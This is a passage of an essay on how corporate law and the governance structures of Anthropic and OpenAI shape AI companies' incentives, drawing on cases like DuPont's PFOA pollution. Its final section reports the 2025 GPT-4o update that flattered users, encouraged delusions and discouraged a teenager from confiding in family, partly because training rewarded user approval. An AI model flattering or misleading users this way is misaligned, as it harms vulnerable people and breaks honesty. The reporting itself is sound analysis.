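Strine's best support is the Delaware case *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay had bought 28.4% of the classified-advert site craigslist, whose two other owners, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, charged nothing for most adverts and did not want to earn more. After eBay launched a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted several measures to stop eBay from ever gaining control and changing craigslist's culture. The judge, William Chandler, struck down two of them. He could not accept a policy that "specifically,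 clearly, and admittedly" aimed not to maximise a for-profit company's value for its shareholders. But eBay had challenged only the defensive measures, and Chandler did not require craigslist to charge for any more of its adverts.

Few decisions get even that much scrutiny, because of the *business judgment rule*. Judges presume that directors acted honestly, on reasonable information and for the company's good. They won't second-guess a decision unless a shareholder can show otherwise, for example by proving that a director stood to gain personally. In 1968 an Illinois court threw out a shareholder's suit against the directors of the Chicago Cubs, a Delaware company. The other nineteen major-league baseball teams played night games, but the Cubs' owner, Philip Wrigley, refused to install floodlights. The shareholder said Wrigley cared more about keeping baseball a daytime sport and about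 the neighbourhood than about profit. Without asking Wrigley for proof, the judges answered that a declining neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run.

Under this rule, the directors of the company that makes the voice-copying tool could add the safeguard with little legal trouble, although it would cost more than it saved in settlements. They could record that a fraud scandal might drive customers away, and no judge would check their calculations. They would take a legal risk only if they wrote that they were adding the safeguard even though it could never benefit shareholders. The rule equally protects a board that discusses the fraud, expects to make money regardless, and launches a lawful product.

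Directors lose this protection if they knowingly break the law for profit, or if they make no attempt to watch for serious dangers. In 2015 three people died after eating Blue Bell ice cream contaminated with listeria. Four years later, in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors because he alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety, even though the company made only ice cream. The directors of an AI company who never asked what its models could do might face a similar suit. Any damages would go to the company rather than to the people it had hurt.

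The duty to shareholders is strictest when a company is for sale. Once directors have decided to sell control for cash, Delaware law requires them to seek the best price. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis applies this rule to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He says Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duty, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. That probably overstates the rule, because a board that hasn't put its company up for sale can refuse a high bid. In 2011 the Delaware judge William Chandler let the directors of Airgas, a gas supplier, block an offer of $70 a share, and another buyer later paid $143. But directors who refuse a large premium risk a lawsuit, which most would rather avoid.

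The case that bears most directly on externalities is *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). James McRitchie, a small Meta shareholder with a diversified portfolio, argued that Meta's directors had a duty to consider how their decisions affected shareholders' other investments. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every large company, and Meta adds a feature that raises its own value by $100 million but costs other companies $300 million, perhaps because their staff sleep badly. The fund gains $1 million on its Meta shares and loses $3 million on its other shares. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the claim, holding that directors owe their duty to shareholders only as owners of Meta. Directors may still avoid harming outsiders when they think doing so is good for Meta. But diversified shareholders, who have the strongest financial reason to want an externality stopped, cannot use company law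 to stop it.

### What boards think the law demands

Delaware directors must aim to benefit their shareholders, but they have so much freedom in choosing how that the law almost never forces them to do harm. Many directors seem not to know this. In *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (2007), Jacob Rose gave experienced directors decisions in which profit conflicted with the public good. They recognised the ethical problem, but some chose profit anyway because they believed the law required it.

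Chief executives' public statements have been a poor guide to the law. In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, said that directors' paramount duty was to shareholders. In 2019, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts, it endorsed running companies for customers, workers and communities too. Directors' legal duties hardly changed between the two statements.

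If directors sincerely but mistakenly believe that the law requires them to put profit first, their company's own lawyers could correct them in an afternoon, making this one of the cheapest reforms available. But a director who owns shares gains from believing that the law made her choose the profitable option, so she has little reason to ask a lawyer whether it did.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

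Since 2013, Delaware has allowed companies to register as public benefit corporations, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. If craigslist had been one, Newmark and Buckmaster could have said openly that they were putting the public ahead of profit. The voice company's directors could likewise record that the safeguard would lose money and that they wanted it for the pensioners' sake.

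The change is smaller than it sounds, because ordinary directors can already do most of this if they are careful about what they write down. *Amoral Drift* reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant for that reason. The form matters most when the company is being sold, because it lets the board consider who the buyer is as well as the price.

The intended beneficiaries also cannot enforce the directors' duty to balance. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to do so, and they must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 20 November 2026, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares, so even a modest investment fund could bring a case. A pensioner who had lost her savings to a scam that used a cloned voice could not, unless she owned enough shares. The fund would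 probably lose, because the law treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a decision that some sensible person might approve. Investors with enough shares to sue are also more likely to complain that profits are too low than that they are too high.

A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders on its purpose at least every two years, but the state doesn't require an outside auditor to check the report. A company can also give up the status. xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC found in 2025.

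Few public benefit corporations trade on a stock exchange, and those that did before Anthropic, such as the spectacles company Warby Parker, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* says that public benefit status gives the company's board "legal latitude" to weigh wider harms, for example when deciding whether to release a model, but that the company wanted something stronger for the challenges it expected.

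### Who controls Anthropic

The stronger protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. When Anthropic went public, it gave its seven founders a majority of the ordinary votes to offset the trust's power. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five kinds of share.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
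|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

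The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote fills the other three, so the founders can choose those by themselves. The public has essentially no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Amazon and Google together hold about 28% of the stock and have even less say.

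The founders can use their majority only if most of them agree on how to cast the Class F vote. Otherwise it splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and the ordinary shareholders in effect decide. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. Selling or giving away stock doesn't weaken the share, so founders who have pledged to donate 80% of their holdings will keep all of their control.

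KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once that share is gone, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Anyone trying to replace the directors elected by ordinary shareholders would then have to win more than one annual election. If the trust's own share passed to someone not committed to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

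The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, and the others are Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Someone who can read a balance sheet and stand up to a chief executive may be a more useful trustee than an expert on neural networks, provided that experts brief them honestly.

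Anthropic's trustees influence the company mainly by choosing its directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't order the company to hold back a model, but they can choose directors who would, and can generally dismiss directors who wouldn't.

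According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of the four seats, the "designated" seat, and refer the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

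Without the designated seat, the trust has three directors of its own choosing, the same number as the founders, so in a serious quarrel the staff could decide whether the trust gets its majority. That fits Mowshowitz's reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, although the employees' vote seems to let them block a particular choice, not take over the other three seats. The staff have reasons to care about safety, and many joined the company because of it, but they also own shares.

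For part of 2026, the trust did not use its full power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of early October. The trust had elected three, other shareholders had elected three, and the seventh seat had been empty since May. Under the charter in force at the time, Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees could have ended that arrangement at any time by filling the seat, but it was still empty when the company filed to go public.

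Some of what *Amoral Drift* said about Anthropic in 2025 is now out of date. It described a five-member board on which the trust would eventually elect three directors, with one seat each for investors and common stockholders. The founders had no special share then, and employees had no vote on disputed directors. The chapter also said that two trustees had left without being replaced and that most of the original five had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses calculation to decide how to do good. Bernanke and his colleagues come from other backgrounds. But one of the chapter's objections still applies. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and some large shareholders can sue the trustees for misconduct. Those shareholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed a profitable but dangerous product.

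### How OpenAI changed its structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, which cannot sell shares. To pay for computing and staff, it later set up for-profit subsidiaries, kept them under the charity's control, and capped investors' returns at up to a hundred times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million under the highest cap could receive $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the charity. OpenAI advised investors to think of the money "in the spirit of a donation". The cap would have limited how much investors kept if profits were very large, but it did little to make them less keen to pursue such profits.

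OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid", but a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought him back. One of the directors who fired him later said they had acted to protect the mission. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review found the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. So the episode is poor evidence that a board chose safety and was overruled for the sake of profit.

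In late 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and giving the charity a stake in it. Under early versions of the plan, the charity would mostly have handed out grants. After negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI completed a different version in October 2025. This version removed the profit cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove every director of the company.

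Under California's agreement with OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee may also order changes to safety procedures or halt a model's release, even if the model has met the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the agreement requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of directors at a public benefit corporation, who may let a large profit outweigh a small danger.

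The foundation and the company are separate organisations, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Normally, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he names decides whether to release it. That decision stands unless the committee steps in to change it.

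OpenAI's arrangement has one advantage over Anthropic's: public officials can enforce it. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if one neglects its purpose, and California also has a signed agreement to rely on. No charity controls Anthropic. If Anthropic's trustees and directors both neglected the mission, only the shareholders, who would be making money from the neglect, could sue them under company law.

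Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its original purpose through a private lawsuit. He accused Altman and the company of abandoning the mission he had helped to fund, and sought $150 billion. OpenAI replied that a charity could never have raised enough money to build advanced AI, and that Musk had himself supported commercial structures while he was involved. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict protects OpenAI from Musk's claim, but the jury did not decide whether the company had betrayed its mission, so the verdict is not evidence for either side on that question.

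### What these structures can withstand

Nobody can buy control of Anthropic on the stock market, and outside investors, even acting together, cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes while the founders agree with one another. So the takeover that drives amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's model could not happen at Anthropic today. Nobody could force OpenAI's foundation out by buying shares either.

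Even a company protected from its shareholders can face pressure from others who supply its money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. If a cautious delay made Anthropic miss such a target, it could lose financing without a shareholder vote. The chipmaker AMD releases some of its investment only as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips. Zinner notes that nobody has shown a supplier using its contracts to pressure the company, and after the listing Anthropic had far more cash than it needed for the next year's commitments, though the contracts would matter more in a bad year.

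A larger gap concerns the directors' authority over managers. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board over releasing a dangerous model. He called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The more a company shields its leaders from investors, the more its conduct depends on their character. Several of these founders started their own labs because they worried about the character of the people in charge elsewhere.

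Outsiders cannot yet judge that gamble properly. In October loops pointed out that neither the agreement governing the trust nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement might restrict how the trust chooses directors, and the trust agreement might let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Later that month, four days before Anthropic's filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms, which is a broader power than choosing directors. The charter did entitle the trust to advance notice of some major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, but that is a weaker right than being able to block them.

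Even if a company published every contract, outsiders wouldn't know how its executives and directors behave. A safety committee that has never vetoed a launch might be one that would approve anything, or the chief executive might be dropping risky launches because he expects it to object. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to publish its directors' discussions, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

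## Short-term pressure or profit itself: evidence from older industries

Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited shareholders' power over their boards. This helps most if companies cause harm because investors press them for quick returns, since directors free of that pressure may still choose harm that is profitable. The AI industry is too young to show whether short-term pressure or profit itself is the cause, but researchers who study older industries have decades of injury records, pollution data and internal memos.

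### What finance chiefs say they would give up

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed executives at another 20 companies. They asked executives what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of the executives said their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said it would delay a new project even at a small cost in value. Only 8% said it would change its accounting assumptions. One finance chief explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't readily challenge an ordinary business decision. An AI developer that dropped a month of safety testing would be making an ordinary business decision.

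In another question, the executives considered an investment that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%, which would make the company more valuable. On average, they put the chance that their company would invest at 80% if earnings would still exactly match analysts' forecasts, but at 59% if earnings would fall ten cents a share short.

The questions were hypothetical, and only about one in ten of the executives approached replied. More importantly, executives at the 46 private companies in the survey answered much as the others did, which makes it harder to blame the stock market. Of them, 86% would cut discretionary spending, and their chance of accepting the investment fell from 79% to 63%. Forty-six is a small sample, but private companies also have budgets to meet, and lenders and owners who dislike surprises.

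### Injuries and pollution when companies just meet forecasts

A company that exactly meets analysts' earnings forecasts, or beats them by a cent or two, is more likely than others to have strained to do so. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) combined company accounts with injury records from the US workplace safety regulator to see whether workers at such companies were harmed. In 35,350 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, they found injury and illness rates 5% to 15% higher when the company met or just beat its forecast. OHS Insider, a trade publication, gives the rates as about one worker in 24 compared with one in 27, or roughly 42 injuries a year per 1,000 workers instead of 37.

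The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had lower injury rates, so a busy year alone doesn't explain the increase well. But nobody observed the managers' decisions, and some companies may have narrowly met or beaten their forecasts and also had more accidents for reasons the data don't capture.

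Between 1994 and 2018, 559 American companies that reported toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released about 15% more in years when they met their earnings forecast or beat it by up to two cents. Production did not rise unusually in those years, but production costs fell relative to sales, which suggests that managers were saving money on pollution control, though the records don't show this directly. Companies with better environmental ratings increased their releases by more, perhaps because a clean record made regulators less likely to scrutinize them.

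The increase did not extend to lead, ozone or sulphur dioxide, which the EPA watches far more closely. But Chinese companies that just met forecasts emitted 0.26 kilograms more sulphur dioxide per 1,000 yuan of output, according to Smith School of Business' *Cooking the Books, Cooking the Planet*. That increase came only from companies under the central government's control, which local inspectors struggle to police. Managers under pressure seem to save money where they expect nobody to stop them.

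All these effects are modest, and most of the injuries and pollution happened in ordinary years. Companies just met the forecast in only about 12% of the yearly results in the American pollution data. If the extra 15% applied evenly to large and small polluters, removing it would cut total releases by less than 2%. About one worker in 27 still got hurt at companies with no sign of strain. Short-termism probably does more damage than these figures show, because counting only companies that just met a forecast leaves out those that cut corners and fell short anyway.

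### Whether stock markets are short-sighted

Economists disagree about whether listing on a stock market makes a company more short-sighted. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested nearly twice as much relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is consistent with worry about the share price holding back investment.

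But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ from private companies in ways other than size and industry. There is also conflicting evidence. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns and found that listed companies invested more, especially in research.

Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that short-sighted markets do little damage to the American economy as a whole. Research spending has grown as a share of the economy, and investors pay high prices for technology companies that earn little today. But research spending might have grown faster without market pressure. Small cuts to maintenance or safety, like those Graham and colleagues asked about, would hardly appear in national figures, so Roe and the researchers who find short-termism inside companies could both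 be right.

Roe also argues that people often blame short-termism for pollution that is really an externality, which a longer horizon would not cure.

Shareholders and analysts can also make companies more careful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety when presenting results. Analysts whose forecasts put managers under pressure may also ask them awkward questions. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that after activist investors pressed companies over the environment, those companies spent more on pollution control and cut their toxic releases, and the air within a mile of their plants improved. A board that shuts out its shareholders may therefore lose pressure to be careful as well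 as pressure to hurry.

### Why polluting could pay at DuPont

The chemical maker DuPont, in business since 1802, had a reputation for thinking long term. In 1984 its board included five members of the founding family and executives from Seagram, its largest shareholder.

From 1951 DuPont's plant in West Virginia used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. By the early 1980s the company's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. DuPont had monitored the babies of seven women who worked with PFOA during pregnancy, and two had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. The company moved its female workers away from the chemical but did not tell the authorities or the neighbours. In 1984 DuPont found PFOA in local tap water, using samples that employees had quietly collected.

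DuPont executives met that May to choose between giving up PFOA, installing an incinerator to limit emissions, and carrying on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents that came out in later lawsuits to calculate what each choice was worth in 1984. Giving up PFOA would have put about $1.1 billion of profit at risk. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or about $19 million in total in 1984 value. Without it, the emissions did at least $369 million of damage, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest, so an incinerator that worked would have cost far less than the damage it prevented.

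For shareholders, the $19 million had to be weighed against the penalties DuPont might one day pay. Those came to about $1.14 billion, nearly all of it in settlements in 2005 and 2017. But in 1984 anyone could earn 9.8% a year on US Treasury bills, so a distant penalty counted for little. At that rate, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984, and all the penalties together about $100 million. The incinerator would therefore have paid for itself only if

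*chance of being caught* × $100 million > $19 million,

which means a chance above 19%.

Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont thought it so likely, because the company's opponents needed several strokes of luck. Through a relative, a farming family whose cattle were dying found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for. A DuPont lawyer had written candidly about PFOA in emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people who had been exposed to a poison, but were not yet ill, claim the cost of medical monitoring. The residents' lawyers spent $70 million of settlement money on a huge health study, which let independent scientists link PFOA to the six diseases. If each of these four events had a 50% chance and was independent of the others, the chance of all four happening would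 be about 6%.

That figure is only an illustration. The events were probably not independent, since strong evidence attracts good lawyers, and someone might have exposed DuPont in another way. But the break-even chance also depends on how soon the company must pay the penalties and how heavily it discounts them.

| When DuPont pays | Cost of the incinerator | Value of the penalties | Chance of being caught that justifies the incinerator |
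|---|---|---|---|
| On the actual dates, discounted at 9.8% | $19 million | $100 million | above 19% |
| Ten years sooner, discounted at 9.8% | $19 million | $255 million | above 7.4% |
| Twenty years sooner, discounted at 9.8% | $19 million | about $650 million | above 3% |
| On the actual dates, with no discounting | about $58 million | $1.14 billion | above 5% |

(For penalties twenty years sooner, Shapira and Zingales give 2.5%, but their own discount rate produces a figure nearer 3%. The last row assumes that the incinerator ran until 2013 and that its costs rose with the 4.2% inflation expected in 1984.)

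DuPont discounted the future at a rate that the government paid to any saver, which was not short-sighted. Even a company that valued a dollar in 2017 as much as a dollar in 1984 would have gone without the incinerator if it put the chance of being caught below 5%, so patience alone would not have made DuPont clean up.

They could influence that chance. When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives showed indifference, in the sense used earlier, by refusing and deciding to "do the study after we are sued".

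DuPont is one company that ended up in court, so its case can't show how often pollution is profitable. The documents also don't show what odds the executives had in mind, and the 19% figure leaves out any damage to the company's reputation. Short-termism may also have played a part, because most of the directors belonged to a bonus plan tied to earnings, but the decision made financial sense without it.

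### When private equity buys nursing homes

Private equity funds buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, then try to sell them at a profit, often within about five years. The companies they own don't have to please stock market investors every quarter. If that quarterly pressure were the main cause of harm, these companies' customers should be relatively safe.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied private equity purchases of American nursing homes, using records of short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The homes that private equity bought took in healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would mislead. The researchers instead compared patients by how close they lived to a private equity home, because those who lived closer were more likely to go there for reasons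 that had little to do with their health. They estimated that going to such a home raised a patient's risk of death by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards fell after the purchases.

The estimate assumes that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home, and it applies only to patients whose choice depended on distance. It also can't separate profit from impatience, because a fund that plans to sell in five years has a short horizon too. Debt payments may also have reduced the staffing budget. But most American nursing homes already ran for profit, so the purchases mainly gave managers stronger financial incentives. A frail patient can't easily judge whether a home has enough nurses, and the owner saves money by employing fewer. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder neglected careful work for the same reason.

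### What carries over to AI companies

Mark Zuckerberg can ignore a bad quarter at Meta, and so can Anthropic's founders as long as they agree with one another. That should weaken the kind of short-term pressure that Caskey and Ozel studied. But DuPont polluted despite having family directors and a large shareholder. Founder control also takes away the power that activist investors used to influence polluters.

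Private ownership is not clearly a protection either. The private companies that Asker and colleagues studied were mostly small and closely held, unlike OpenAI, which repeatedly seeks billions of dollars from outside investors. A funding round could put pressure on managers much as an earnings forecast does. In principle, researchers could check whether products launched just before a funding round cause more harm than others, but with so few large developers, they would have far less data than Caskey and Ozel's 35,350 records.

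AI developers also replace their models within months, whereas DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon for six decades. Some of the harm from AI appears at once. When Grok edited photographs of women to undress them, the women could see the pictures within minutes. If a penalty follows in three years, a company that discounts at 10% a year still counts each dollar of it as 75 cents. At the same rate, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984. For quick harms like this, the company's decision depends much more on the chance of having to pay than on its patience.

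Harms that emerge slowly are closer to DuPont's case. If it takes five years to discover that the tutoring company's answer button held pupils back, the company will probably have replaced its model several times by then, and researchers may not be able to test the one those pupils used.

Proving what caused the harm may also be harder with AI. PFOA stays in the blood, so scientists could measure how much of it people near the plant had absorbed. No similar measurement shows whether a chatbot made a teenager lonelier or whether he was already lonely and turned to it for company. In other ways AI is easier to investigate. Anyone can buy access to a commercial chatbot and test it, while DuPont's neighbours had never heard of PFOA. A chatbot's conversations can also leave a written record of what it told a user, though the company usually holds that record and may delete it before anyone asks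 for it.

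## Do AI firms trade users' wellbeing for engagement?

The firms hold those conversations, so outsiders learn how chatbots affect people mainly from what firms admit, what their staff tell reporters, and what researchers can test. Critics suspect that firms sacrifice users' wellbeing for *engagement*, meaning how often, how long and how loyally people use a product. High engagement isn't bad in itself. A pupil who opens a tutoring app every evening may be learning a great deal or may just be getting the app to give the answers, and the usage figures would look the same.

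The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because of its *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

### How a rating button produced flattery

Late in a model's training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, and follows the company's published rules for its models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

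Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a café that serves only soggy cereal. An honest answer gets 8 points from the other signals and 5 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 8. If the ratings have a weight of *w*, the honest answer scores 8 + 5*w* and the flattering one 6 + 8*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above two-thirds. If two engineers separately test changes that each raise *w* from 0 to 0.4, neither will see a problem. When the changes are combined, *w* is 0.8 and the training favours flattery.

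These numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes something similar. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers made many versions of a ChatGPT update and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different users different versions at the same time and comparing the results. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

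Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH, and one member said it felt off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI weighed the good figures against its testers' impressions and decided to launch HH. A week later, it publicly called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its own rules required the model to avoid it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

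The two accounts agree on the order of events but differ on several points that affect how much blame OpenAI deserves.

| | OpenAI's account | The New York Times investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' warning | Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | Testers found it too flattering, and the team set up a channel on Slack, the office messaging service, to discuss sycophancy |
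| A/B tests | The users who tried it seemed to like it | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Fault in training | Several changes may have combined | OpenAI gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked |
| Version restored | An earlier one with more balanced responses | One from March that was also sycophantic |

The disagreement about the testers may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Slack channel could have been part of those discussions. But it matters whether the testers told decision-makers that the model flattered people or only that something about its tone bothered them. Employees who lost the argument may remember their warning as clearer than it was, and OpenAI, which was writing while users mocked its product, had reason to describe it as vaguer.

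On daily returns, OpenAI says only that its A/B tests look at "usage patterns", among other things. It doesn't say that HH raised usage or that this influenced the launch. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had introduced usage metrics in 2023, when some colleagues saw no reason to care how often people used a research demonstration. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become important to the company. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that it tracks returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is partly true, but a high return rate could also come from flattery. Nobody in the published interviews describes an executive choosing flattery to raise it.

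### The version that OpenAI went back to

OpenAI withdrew HH quickly. Users complained immediately, and late on the Sunday after the launch the company changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

That version, called GG, dated from late March. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GG again became the default for hundreds of millions of people.

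Most of the reported harm can't be blamed on HH, which was in general use for less than a week. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life about two weeks before HH appeared. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents are suing OpenAI. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its 800 million weekly users would become ill in any week anyway. The conversations are stronger evidence. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, which no careful adviser would have said.

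OpenAI had received warnings before HH. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and Altman asked some of his lieutenants to investigate. The same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published research that included a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use it more.

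The researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea "fell by the wayside" until severe cases became known months later. A break reminder takes little effort to add and is easy to reverse, so it was worth trying even without strong evidence. Meanwhile, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not for signs of distress.

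In its account of the episode, OpenAI said it had not primarily focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research there, had tested an earlier model in 2020 because the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. She found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed answers to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some of the harm to users, she told the Times, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her warning shows that the company once knew of the risk, but the people who approved GPT-4o five years later may not have had it in mind.

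### What changed after GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional beliefs more. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory worked with the child-safety group Common Sense Media to compare the two models, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI also added break reminders, began looking for discussions of suicide, and set up alerts for parents about children at risk. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promised a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact.

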